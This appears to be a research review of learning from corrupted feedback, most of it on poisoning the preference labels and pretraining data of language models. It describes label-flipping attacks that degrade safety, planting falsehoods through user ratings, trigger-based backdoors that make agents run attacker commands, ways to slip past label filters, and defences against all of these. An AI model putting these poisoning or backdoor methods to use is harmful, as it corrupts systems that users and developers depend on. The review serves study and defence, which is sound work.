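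Good explanations can limit a learner to one mistake where labels alone would allow endless mistakes. Suppose each example is an infinite list of yes-no features, and one unknown feature determines the label. A learner that receives only labels can be wrong in every round, because infinitely many features always remain possible. With explanations, the learner can predict "no" every time and point to an example in which every feature is "no". When the learner first makes a mistake, the overseer has to name the feature that determines the label, and the learner can then predict every label correctly.

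Let d be the smallest number of mistakes that a learner making no random choices can guarantee when every label and explanation follows the overseer's rule. In this example, d is 1. Now suppose that up to k rounds are *exceptions*, in which the label, the explanation or both may be wrong. A simple strategy is to run the best error-free learner and restart it from scratch whenever it has made d + 1 mistakes. True feedback could never cause that many, so each restart uses up at least one exception. There can be at most k restarts, followed by at most d more mistakes, for a total of

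k(d + 1) + d = (k + 1)d + k.

The same argument works for many other kinds of interactive feedback. The total has the same form as the number of questions needed by a bisection that repeats each question until k + 1 answers agree. On the dial, a weighted search needs far fewer questions. Bar Oz and colleagues prove that such a saving isn't always possible with explanations. For some classes of overseers, any learner can be forced to make at least (k + 1)d − k − 2 mistakes. With d = 10 and k = 3, that is 35 mistakes, close to the restart strategy's maximum of 43.

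On the dial, every answer concerns the same boundary, so the learner must do extra work to locate each lie but keeps what it learned from the true answers. In the proof, the learner can't combine the overseers' explanations in this way. The proof uses secret sharing, a method from cryptography that splits a secret into parts so that any d parts reveal it but d − 1 parts reveal nothing about it. Each earlier example that the learner can cite has its own secret. To learn the overseer's rule, the learner must cite the same example in d wrong predictions and collect d explanations.

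An exception gives one of these examples the wrong label. Explanations that refer to it contain no useful information, but the learner can't detect this until it has made d mistakes. It must then start again with another example, because parts of different secrets can't be combined. Each exception can therefore cause about d mistakes, so k multiplies d instead of adding to it.

Even rare exceptions can cause many mistakes in this setting. If d is 10 and 2.5% of a long series of rounds are exceptions, the adversary can force mistakes in about 22% of the rounds. With labels alone, k of them false, a learner facing a problem of the same difficulty d can limit its expected mistakes to k plus a term that grows like √(kd) + d. For large k, this is not much more than one mistake per false label.

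The secret-sharing class is artificial, and real explanations overlap much more. For example, a remark about a wet floor applies to many runs, not just the pair being discussed. Bar Oz and colleagues mention a more natural class, in which the examples fall into m groups and a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. In this class, d grows as m², but each exception adds only about m mistakes. They leave open which properties of a problem make false explanations lead to many mistakes.

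### Testing a constraint before accepting it

A learner can avoid some of this waste by checking an explanation before relying on it. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026), a learner recommends films to a simulated user, who makes comments like "I wanted something from the 90s". The learner treats "from the 1990s" as a proposed requirement. It recommends films that meet this requirement and those it has already accepted, and drops the proposal as soon as a comment contradicts any of these requirements. After a fixed number of tests without a contradiction, it accepts the proposed requirement permanently.

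If each test has a 50% chance of contradicting a false requirement, the requirement has a 3% chance of surviving five tests. But tests use up recommendations, and when the learner could make only 20, three tests per requirement gave a success rate of 78%, compared with 73% for five. With 60 recommendations, five tests gave a success rate of 86%.

Li and colleagues then corrupted the requirements that the learner extracted from the comments. Each one had a fixed chance of being replaced by a wrong requirement of the same kind, such as the wrong decade. As this chance rose from 0 to 20% and 50%, the learner's success rate fell from 90% to 74% and 60%. The success rate of a learner that accepted each requirement without testing it fell from 23% to 16% and 8%. Its low score without corruption shows that testing does more than protect against false requirements.

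The experiment left the test itself intact. In the theory, the learner may miss a contradiction but must never see one that isn't there, so errors go in only one direction, as with half-lies. A false alarm would make the learner reject a true requirement. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a true requirement would pass five tests 77% of the time, and three true requirements would all pass only 46% of the time. Longer tests would catch more false requirements but also reject more true ones. The learner can propose a rejected requirement again only after accepting a different one.

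A reliable detector made a large difference. In a version that chose its proposals at random, replacing the rule-based detector with a language model cut the success rate from 57% to 21%. An adversary who controlled the user's comments could attack the detector directly by contradicting true requirements, which the corruption experiment doesn't cover.

### Confusion near the boundary and late interventions

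Other recent robot experiments use errors that are closer to ordinary human mistakes than random flips are. In *COLLIE*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) taught simulated robots a range of movements from as few as 40 short clips that an overseer marked "good", "neutral" or "bad". To imitate a person unsure where danger begins, they randomly labelled every state within a band around the safety boundary as neutral or bad.

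The score counted the different patches of ground the robot visited, with +1 for each safe patch and −1 for each unsafe one. When a four-legged robot had to go north, its score fell from 1,333 without noise to 1,185 with a band of width 0.5 and 1,084 with a band of width 1. When it had to stay within a certain area, the scores under the same three conditions were 362, 369 and 361. These are averages over five runs with a simulated overseer. Runs of the northward task varied by more than 100 points, so the smaller drop in that task could be chance.

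Labeling mistakes at the edge of a hazard do limited harm because they move the learned boundary only a little. A false label deep inside the hazard may do more. The method classifies each state by its distance from the nearest clip of each kind, not by a majority among several clips, so one false "neutral" there could make all the states around it look acceptable. Luan and colleagues didn't include such labels in their noise test.

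People can also give the right correction too late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies supervisors who take control of a simulated car when it makes a mistake. A supervisor who brakes just before a crash shows the learner how to avoid the crash, but not how to avoid the error that led to it. A distracted supervisor may also not intervene at all, and the learner may then treat bad driving as good.

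They solve this by asking the supervisor afterwards how late each intervention was, on a scale from 1 for a minor error to 4 for an intervention that came too late. The learner uses the answers to compare stretches of driving. If a supervisor who waits for level 3 interrupts one stretch, while a supervisor who steps in at level 2 lets another continue, the interrupted stretch must have gone worse. If the two levels are the other way round, the learner draws no conclusion.

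Zhu and colleagues trained a car with human supervisors on a simulated highway. The trained car crashed or left its permitted lanes in 34% of drives and travelled 928 units on average. The researchers then replaced the supervisors' own ratings with the level of attention the supervisors had been asked to maintain, which often didn't match how they behaved. The failure rate rose to 58% and the average distance fell to 706. This was still better than a method that learned only from the supervisors' actions, which failed in 85% of drives and averaged 510 units. An older method that treats uninterrupted driving as good failed every time.

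This test falsifies the reported delay but not the decision to intervene. A separate experiment with a simulated humanoid and an artificial supervisor shows the effect of delay itself more clearly. With datasets of equal size, the method that learned only from the supervisor's actions scored 4,165 when interventions came early, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones. Late interventions make the data less useful here but don't permanently rule anything out, whereas a late push in Safe MPC Alignment could remove the correct weights altogether.

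### A constraint learner that assumes no mistakes

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn a safety limit from comparisons between runs and from labels that mark each run "safe" or "unsafe". They assume this feedback contains no noise or inconsistencies, and leave mistaken judgements and attacks to future work.

Their method addresses a different source of error. The usual model for preference labels learns which run is worse but tends to underestimate how bad the worst runs are, so it may approve behaviour whose average cost is above the limit. Their method trains the learner to place unsafe runs above the limit by more than a margin δ. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, this reduced the average cost from 27.0 to 18.5.

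With the same margin, a false "unsafe" label makes the learner more cautious than it would have been under the usual model. For a run that the learner places exactly at the limit, an "unsafe" label pushes the estimated cost up with a force of 0.73 when δ is 1, compared with 0.50 without the margin. The margin does not change the force of a false "safe" label.

False "safe" labels can do more harm when the learner later adjusts δ so that its predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share the overseer reports. If the overseer misses half of the unsafe runs, an accurate learner will appear to overestimate the danger. The adjustment then reduces the margin meant to keep the learner from underestimating the danger.

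## How few flipped labels can mislead a model trained on human preferences?

A few hundred false labels out of 100,000 can seriously mislead a model if an attacker chooses which ones to flip. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) flipped 0.5% of the labels used to train a small model to recognise safe responses, and its error rate on safety tests rose from 7.7% to 16.9%. Flipping 5% of the labels at random hardly changed the error rate. The number of flips an attacker needs depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn and how strongly the remaining labels contradict it.

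### From labels to a language model

Each preference label shows which of two responses to the same prompt was preferred. In RLHF, developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then train the language model to write responses that score well, while keeping it close to the original model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labels, making each preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

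In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) consider the most realistic attacker to be a malicious annotator, who sees a prompt and two responses and can change only the label. Members of the public could also corrupt the labels. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) points out that many datasets consist of ratings by people using a model "in the wild".

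### Flipping labels and adding data

An attacker who flips labels has to work with the prompts and responses already in the dataset, while one who adds data can write new ones. These may include a *trigger*, a phrase or other pattern that lets the attacker plant a *backdoor*, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when the trigger does.

An attacker may aim to do general damage or to change one kind of behaviour. General damage makes a model worse at many things, so ordinary tests are likely to reveal it. A targeted attack leaves other behaviour unchanged, so those tests are more likely to miss it.

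Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out how much data an attacker has to add to steer training towards a chosen target model. They assume the attacker knows everything about the training and can write responses with any features. For both RLHF and DPO, their upper bounds on the number of added preference pairs grow roughly in proportion to the size of the clean dataset.

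This shows how many added pairs are enough, but a better attack might need fewer. Their lower bound, which covers only DPO, can't rule that out for a large dataset, because its formula subtracts the number of clean pairs and so falls below zero.

### The smallest number of flips

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove a lower bound on the number of flips needed that remains useful for large datasets, in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. It applies to DPO with a *log-linear* model, in which a fixed list of features describes each response and training changes only the weight of each feature. Each list, treated as a vector, has a magnitude of at most 1.

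During training, each label pushes the weights towards the features of the preferred response and away from those of the rejected one. The push is weaker if the model already gives the preferred response a high probability. If the model gives the person's choice a 90% probability, the label pushes with a force of 0.1β, where β is a setting of DPO, not the reliability of the rater. Flipping the label makes the same pair push in the opposite direction with a force of 0.9β, so the total change is β. The change is also β if the model gives the choice a 50% probability, because the force goes from 0.5β in one direction to 0.5β in the other.

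A flip therefore always changes the total push by β times the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the current weights are. This gives a minimum number of flips in three steps:

1. Training settles where the pushes from all the labels, together with a pull back towards the starting model, cancel out. At the attacker's target weights, the true labels still leave a net push of some strength G. The flips have to cancel it.
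2. Two arrows of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so one flip can cancel at most 2β.
3. The attacker therefore needs at least G/(2β) flips. If the attacker accepts a leftover push of strength ε at the target, the minimum is (G − ε)/(2β).

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, 1,000 of which concern one dangerous topic, and an attacker wants the model to give the person's choice only a 10% probability on those 1,000. Each of those pairs then pushes against the target with a force of 0.9β. If their feature differences all have length 1 and point the same way, and the pushes from the other 99,000 pairs cancel out, G is 900β. The attacker then needs at least 450 flips, or 0.45% of the dataset. Flipping labels within the topic would take 900 flips, because each one cancels only β.

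G is a sum over all the pairs, so a dataset ten times as large with the same mix of topics has a minimum number of flipped labels about ten times as high. For an attack that the clean labels contradict, the minimum is therefore roughly a fixed percentage of the labels. That percentage can be tiny if few labels concern the attacker's topic.

A defender can calculate the minimum number of flipped labels needed to produce any given target model, even without knowing who might attack or which labels they would flip. If the minimum is 450 and the least trusted group of raters supplies only 300 labels, that group can't produce that model by flipping its own labels. The calculation assumes the defender has the true labels. If K of the labels are already false, the minimum may be off by up to K flips. The calculation also covers only one target, and a slightly less harmful model may need far fewer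 flips.

An attack that reaches the minimum number of flips can still fail, because the flips must also push in the right direction. Yang and colleagues give a stricter test that accounts for direction. Suppose the net push is ten times as strong as the largest change one flip can make. Ten flips might be enough if the pairs' feature differences all point the same way, but the attacker needs at least 100 if they are all at right angles to one another. If the similarity between any two is at most 0.2, on a scale from 0 for right angles to 1 for parallel, the attacker needs at least 21. A dataset of varied comparisons is therefore harder to attack than one that repeats the same comparison.

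In a test with 50 pairs from a dataset of human preferences, Yang and colleagues flipped seven labels. The resulting model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the intended target. But they had built the target itself from seven flips, so the test confirms that the mathematics works and doesn't show how far seven flips could move a model of an attacker's choice.

The same argument gives a minimum for added data. An added pair pushes with a force of less than 2β if its features obey the same length limit, so the attacker needs more than G/(2β) added pairs. In practice, additions are less efficient than flips because, at the target weights, the model already agrees with most of the pairs an attacker would want to add, and each of those pairs pushes with less than half its full force. A flip has its full effect because it removes a true label and adds a false one.

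These minimums are not guaranteed for a full neural network. Training also changes the network's features, so the effect of a flipped label depends on the model's state at that point in training.

### Fewer flips for the same result

Different sets of labels can produce the same reward model, so an attacker may be able to choose a set that requires fewer flips. Kusaka and colleagues study how many flips this saves when the features are fixed. A reward model with n features reaches its final weights when n sums over the dataset balance, and the labels affect the weights only through those sums. With 160,800 pairs and 3,072 features, there are over 50 times as many labels as sums, which means that many different sets of labels lead to the same weights.

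They derive upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of flips, assuming that the attacker can adjust each label's probability smoothly instead of having to flip the label or leave it alone. The bounds also imply that adding features never reduces the number of flips such an attack needs, as long as the features stay fixed, because each added feature gives the attacker another sum to match.

To test this on whole language models, Kusaka and colleagues started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer responses, then looked for a smaller set of flips to do the same thing. The models were Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Llama 2, all trained with DPO. The preference data came from two public datasets, HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs) and PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs).

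| Dataset | Model | Increase in length with 5% flipped | Smaller share flipped | Increase in length with the smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 3.5% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 7B | 108% | 3.5% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama 2 13B | 163% | 4.0% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 4.3% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 7B | 29% | 4.5% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama 2 13B | 25% | 4.6% | 37% |

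Flipping 5% of the labels more than doubled the length of the Llama models' responses on HH-RLHF. The smaller sets of flips didn't always preserve the effect. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, using 30% fewer flips halved the effect. The Llama results on that dataset vary too much between runs to show whether using fewer flips weakened the effect. On a third dataset, which had fewer training pairs than the models had features, the method did not reduce the number of flips needed, as the theory would suggest.

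### Flips aimed at safety

Shi and colleagues tested how flipped labels affect safety. They trained reward models from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 pairs that mostly concern safe and unsafe responses. They flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, either at random or by choosing the pairs from which the models learned most about safety. The table shows how often the smaller model then picked the better response in tests of safety and of ordinary conversation.

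| Labels flipped | Safety, chosen flips | Conversation, chosen flips | Safety, random flips | Conversation, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3% | 89.4% | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| 0.5% | 83.1% | 89.1% | 93.2% | 91.9% |
| 1% | 79.7% | 89.1% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| 2.5% | 78.1% | 87.7% | 92.0% | 88.3% |
| 5% | 71.8% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 84.1% |

The first 510 or so chosen flips lowered the safety score by nine points, and the next 4,600 lowered it by another eleven. The larger model was no more resistant to the attack. Its score fell from 94.9% to 86.9% with 0.5% of labels flipped, and to 75.1% with 5% flipped.

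Conversation scores stayed close to their original level throughout, so a developer who tested only general quality would not have noticed the problem. Choosing the flips by the gap between the two responses' reward scores caused more general damage. At a 5% flip rate, this method lowered the smaller model's safety score to 77.7% and its conversation score to 57.5%, the latter not much better than guessing.

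Shi and colleagues measured only the reward models, and damage to a model's preferences doesn't fully carry over to its responses. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test of DPO on HH-RLHF with 10% of the pairs poisoned. The attack produced the response the attacker wanted in 30% of cases for a Pythia model and only 7% for a Qwen model. One likely reason is that DPO compares two responses, so it can make the poisoned response more likely than the other response in the pair while both remain less likely than some third response.

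The attackers in these experiments can also see the whole dataset and flip any label in it, which a single rater cannot do. Some experiments use far more flips than a real attacker might manage. For example, the later paper *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) flips 48,000 of 160,000 labels, and describes this 30% rate as a stress test, not an estimate of how common attacks are.

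### Attacks through ordinary ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that a user can teach a model a falsehood using only prompts and "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" ratings. This user has less control than an attacker who can add any data, because the model writes the responses. But the user can prompt the model so that it sometimes states the falsehood, and upvote those responses. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model can come to repeat the falsehood to everyone, even in conversations very unlike the attacker's.

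They used this method to teach a model about an invented animal, to plant fake financial news and to make it write insecure code. The main model was Zephyr-7B, trained on 2,000 examples, 200 of which came from the attacker. To find the largest effect such training could have, they also put the false statements directly into the training data. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. The 97% and 93% figures assume direct access to the training data, so an attacker with only an ordinary user's access should expect a smaller effect.

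In these experiments the attacker supplied one example in ten, which no single user of a popular service could do. Among a million ratings, 200 poisoned ones would be only 0.02%. They could still work if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, and Hillel and colleagues point to evidence from another stage of training that it may.

### When the count matters more than the percentage

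That evidence comes from *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text before it is trained on preferences. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

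The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Training on more than twenty times as much clean text didn't protect the largest model.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on example answers. The poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

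The log-linear model suggests how this can be true even though the minimum number of flipped labels grows with the dataset. Suppose the attacker wants to change only what the model does after a trigger, and no clean pair contains anything like that trigger. The clean labels then pull just as they would on an unpoisoned model, where all the pulls balance. The attacker has to overcome only the pull towards the starting model, which doesn't grow with the dataset, so a fixed number of added pairs can be enough. Flipping labels alone can't achieve this, because none of the existing pairs involves the trigger.

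On this account, the percentage of poisoned examples matters when clean data counteract the attack, and their absolute number matters when clean data are irrelevant to the attacker's goal. An invented animal is an easy target because no other user's ratings concern it. A general preference for unsafe responses is harder to instil because thousands of true labels counteract it. The distinction is less clear in real networks. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of their backdoors, even though that text didn't contain the trigger. They didn't test preference labels.

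They also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages of training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models that carry out tasks on a user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read) to make the models run an attacker's command whenever a certain kind of file path appeared. All the later training data, including the preference labels, were clean.

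In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries for 92.0% of test prompts before DPO, 91.3% after DPO, and 92.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. True preference labels about other matters did not remove the backdoor. The final rate was lower in smaller models, at 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 0.6 billion. A different trigger, made of rare characters, reached only 10.5% even in the largest model.

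Hu and colleagues' attack still occasionally produced harmful commands when they poisoned only one token in 200,000, or about 500,000 tokens in total. Souly and colleagues reliably produced gibberish with a similar amount, the 420,000 tokens in their 250 documents, so the amount of poison an attacker needs probably depends on how complicated the behaviour is. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model, so their results don't show whether the amount of poison needed stays constant as datasets grow.

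### How far the comparison with a batch of questions goes

An attacker who sees a preference dataset before training can choose to flip the labels that will do the most harm. The same is true of a batch of questions on the speed dial, where a liar can hide the exact limit by falsifying half the answers to a single comparison, which may be a tiny fraction of the batch. Shi and colleagues' results follow this pattern, since flipping a carefully chosen 0.5% of the labels harmed safety far more than flipping 5% at random.

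This analogy is imperfect because language models generalise from one example to another. On the dial, no other comparison in the batch can correct a false answer at 700. A language model, however, can learn that a response is dangerous from thousands of similar pairs, which may outweigh a few false labels about that response. Generalisation can also spread the damage. Hu and colleagues' models reacted to file paths that had never appeared in the poisoned text.

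The second difference is that preference labels contain errors and disagreements before anyone attacks them. Shi and colleagues' results with random flips suggest that a model can tolerate a good deal of error if it is evenly spread. Honest mistakes are often less evenly spread, for instance if raters tend to misjudge long responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulated errors that depend on which responses are being compared, and found that ordinary DPO's performance fell quickly as these errors became more common.

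Disagreement among honest raters also reduces the number of labels an attacker has to flip. If 100 raters all prefer the same response, an attacker has to flip 51 labels to reverse the majority. If they are split 55 to 45, six flips are enough. People often disagree most about questions near the safety boundary, so a few false labels can move the boundary there even when they would have no effect on clearer cases.

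## What protects a learner against poisoned feedback?

A developer who suspects that some preference labels are false can train in a way that limits the influence of any small group of labels, remove labels that look wrong, test the result against labels the attacker can't reach, or ask several people about each item. Each defence relies on an assumption about the errors, and can increase the damage if that assumption is wrong. For example, one method that works very well against randomly flipped labels made a targeted attack nearly four times as damaging.

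### Leaving out the pairs that could do most harm

Yang and colleagues base a defence on their earlier result that, in log-linear DPO, flipping a preference label changes the total gradient by an amount that stays fixed throughout training and never exceeds 2β. The size of that change is the same whichever response the label favours. A defender can therefore score each pair by the harm a flip could do, even without knowing which labels in a poisoned dataset are false.

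The method, Trim-K, needs a number K at least as large as the number of flips. It removes the K pairs with the highest scores and runs ordinary DPO on the rest, without trying to find the false labels. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the top K less weight.

The guarantee compares this training with ordinary DPO on the full dataset with true labels. Suppose there are N = 100,000 pairs and K = 500. The 500 highest-scoring pairs all have the maximum score of 2β, and no other pair scores above 0.5β. Without a defence, 500 flips can change the average push by up to 500 × 2β/100,000, or 0.01β. After trimming, they can change it by at most Kδ/(N − K), or about 0.0025β, where δ is the highest remaining score.

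But trimming also discards the true labels among those 500 pairs. The paper bounds this loss by Kδ plus the sum of the removed scores, all divided by N, which is 0.0125β here. This brings the total to 0.015β, more than the 0.01β that the flips could have caused without a defence. The same happens with any dataset, because the sum of the removed scores divided by N is the most harm that K flips can do to ordinary DPO. Trimming helps only if the real loss is well below its bound, for instance because the model can learn much the same from the remaining pairs as from the removed ones.

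The proof's limit on how far the final weights can move is the total divided by μ, which measures how strongly training pushes the weights back when they leave the point of balance. Since μ can be tiny, the limit can be very loose. Yang and colleagues therefore also test an extra pull towards the starting weights. This makes the divisor larger, but the model then learns less from true labels.

They ran their stress test, with 30% of the labels flipped, on log-linear models trained on 160,000 pairs from Reddit. The attacker flipped labels at random, flipped the highest-scoring pairs, or chose flips to push the weights in the opposite direction from clean training. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each model's probabilities for 100 candidate responses and those of a model trained on true labels. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

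| Training method | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Extra pull only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with extra pull | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for a known flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Less weight for labels that fit badly | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |

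Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs it removes, which is the easiest case for it. The remaining 0.018 came from discarding data, since trimming a clean dataset by the same amount gave the same figure. Against the targeted attack, Trim-K alone did worse than no defence. It removed 42% of the false labels but also nearly 28,000 true ones. Adding the extra pull helped a great deal, though the pull without Trim-K achieved most of that improvement.

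A method designed to handle changes in the kind of data a model receives, rather than poisoned feedback, did slightly better against the targeted attack, with a divergence of 0.103. But its divergence was 0.096 even when every label was true. It too penalises distance from the starting weights, which limits how much the model learns from true labels as well as false ones.

This trade-off helps the defender only when the attack is large. In tests with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, Trim-K with the extra pull diverged at least twice as much as ordinary DPO when 5% of the labels were false. It beat ordinary DPO on all three datasets only when 20% or 30% were false. Few real attackers could falsify even 5% of a large dataset, so this defence may well do more harm than the attacks it prevents.

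The guarantee also fails if K is too small. In experiments with 20% of labels flipped, though, the versions with the extra pull beat ordinary DPO for every assumed K from zero to 32%. When Yang and colleagues picked the K that performed best, it was below the true number of flips in 21 of 36 cases, so good performance doesn't show that K is large enough for the guarantee to hold. Picking K this way also required a cleanly trained model for comparison, which a real defender wouldn't have.

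Neither the guarantee nor the minimum number of flips extends to neural networks. In a test with a very small network and 30% of labels flipped, Trim-K with the extra pull still reduced the divergence from 0.213 to 0.115, and recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced it to 0.106.

### Correcting for a known rate of random flips

The correction in the table comes from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, who proposed it in 2024 for labels that flip independently at a known rate ε. If ℓ is the usual loss for a label and ℓ′ is the loss for the opposite label, the corrected loss is

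[(1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′]/(1 − 2ε).

When ε is 0.3, this comes to 1.75ℓ − 0.75ℓ′. If ℓ is the loss for the true label, the learner gets 1.75ℓ − 0.75ℓ′ in 70% of cases and 1.75ℓ′ − 0.75ℓ in the other 30%. On average the ℓ′ terms cancel, leaving exactly ℓ, the loss the learner would have had with true labels. This explains the excellent result with random flips.

The formula also helps explain the poor result against the targeted attack. Flipping a label swaps ℓ and ℓ′, which changes the corrected loss 1/(1 − 2ε) times as much as the ordinary loss, or 2.5 times as much at ε = 0.3. The effects of random flips mostly cancel, so magnifying them does little harm, but an attacker's flips all work towards one goal, so their magnified effects add up.

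### Fitting the labels that agree with one another

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a stronger attacker, who inspects the whole dataset and alters a fraction ε of the pairs, changing the recorded behaviour as well as the labels. The learner looks for the reward model that best explains a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs and ignores the rest. It fits a model, keeps the pairs that the model explains best, refits to those, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Unlike Trim-K, which drops a pair because a false label there could do harm, this learner drops a pair because its label disagrees with the others.

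How well this works depends on coverage, which is how much the comparisons reveal about each feature that affects the reward. With full coverage, the final policy falls short of the best one by an amount roughly proportional to ε. With weaker coverage, the learner keeps a range of plausible reward functions and picks the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. The bound grows as √ε or, under one of the assumptions, as the fourth root of ε, in which case halving it requires a sixteenfold reduction in corrupted pairs. All the bounds also grow with the number of features and the length of the behaviour. The learner has to know ε.

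Poor coverage matters because an attacker can concentrate on a topic that few labels cover. Suppose again that 1,000 of 100,000 pairs are about one dangerous topic and that the other pairs are irrelevant to it. An attacker who flips the labels on 501 of those 1,000 pairs alters only about 0.5% of the dataset. A learner that allows for 1% of labels being wrong can then discard the 499 true labels as errors, because the false labels outnumber them.

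### Removing labels that look wrong

Shi and colleagues score labels to find which ones an attacker should flip to damage safety, and use the same scores to decide which labels to remove. They first train a reward model, then a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the reward model's internal activity into 16,384 features, many of which match a recognisable concept. They look for features that activate differently on preferred and rejected responses, and have the language model GPT-4o rate how closely each relates to safety. That leaves 32 features, including one that activates on harmful, explicit or discriminatory material.

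A pair's score measures how much safer the preferred response looks than the rejected one on these 32 features. A negative score suggests that the label favours the less safe response. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3% to 94.2% and the larger one's from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0% and 94.3%, so choosing pairs by score added one or two points.

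Removing more than 4% brought no further gain. Shi and colleagues think heavier filtering discards rare but informative borderline cases. A learner needs these cases to place a safety boundary, but a correct label on one can easily look like a mistake.

They applied the filter to the original datasets, not to the poisoned ones. The filter would probably work well against their attack. Flipping a label swaps the preferred and rejected responses, so a pair with a score of +5 becomes one with a score of −5. The attack flips the highest-scoring pairs, which makes them the lowest-scoring ones, and the filter removes those first. This prediction assumes that the 32 features remain reliable after the reward model has learned from poisoned labels.

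An attacker who knows about the filter can avoid it. If the filter removes every pair below −2, the attacker flips only pairs that score less than +2. Each of those flips does less damage, so the attacker needs more of them, but the attack is still possible. Kusaka and colleagues showed that different sets of flips can produce the same reward function, so the attacker may also have some choice about which labels to flip. The attacker can also avoid the filter by targeting a danger that none of the 32 features represents.

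The last row of Yang and colleagues' table gives some evidence that filtering can backfire. The method in that row, also from 2024, gives less weight to labels that the model fits badly, on the theory that those labels are wrong. It did worse than ordinary DPO under all three kinds of flips. Under the targeted attack, its divergence was 1.066, compared with 0.289 for ordinary DPO, even though the attacker hadn't adapted to the defence. Once false labels have shaped the model, it fits the true labels badly, so the method gives those less weight.

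### Testing against trusted labels

A defender who can't tell which training labels are false can still protect some labels from the attacker. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) does this with recorded runs of simulated robots. A run is unsafe if a measured total, such as time spent in a hazard, exceeds a limit. A model learns to score whole runs for safety from 1,000 comparisons between short clips, and the robot will imitate the runs with high scores. Before the robot imitates any runs, the learner draws 200 at random and gets a trusted label for whether each one exceeded the limit.

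The test starts with the top 15% of runs. Suppose 28 of the 200 checked runs fall in that group. If more than a quarter of the group were unsafe, the chance of finding three or fewer unsafe runs among the 28 would be about 5%, and the chance of finding four or fewer would be more than 10%. The learner therefore certifies the group if it finds at most three. It then tests the top 20%, the top 25% and so on, and stops at the first group that fails. If the top 15% fails, it certifies nothing. The chance of certifying a group in which more than a quarter of the runs are unsafe is at most 10%.

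False comparisons can't break this guarantee, because the proof holds for any scores. A poisoned scoring model puts more unsafe runs near the top, so more of them turn up in the random sample and the learner refuses more often. When Haroon and Fleming flipped 30% of the comparisons at random, the proportion of safe runs in the selected group fell by 5 to 14 percentage points on navigation tasks and by 38 points on a swimming task. The rate of false certificates never rose above 10%. The proof also covers flips chosen by an attacker, as long as the learner fixes the scores before it draws the 200 runs.

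The 10% limit applies to the chance of issuing a false certificate, not the chance that an issued certificate is false. For a simulated ant whose top-scoring runs were too often unsafe, 6,000 fresh samples produced only 25 certificates, and all 25 were false. An attacker who spoils the scores can cause the same problem on other tasks, because certificates become rare and the few that are issued are flukes. A developer who redraws the sample after each refusal makes a false certificate more likely. If 5% of samples lead to one, 20 attempts produce at least one 64% of the time.

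Haroon and Fleming's remedy is to estimate how often the test would pass and report that rate with the certificate. Dividing 10% by the rate gives an upper limit on the chance that the certificate is false. If the test passes half the time, at most 20% of its certificates are false. The estimate comes from the same 200 labels, and in their checks it was too optimistic for tasks that rarely pass the test.

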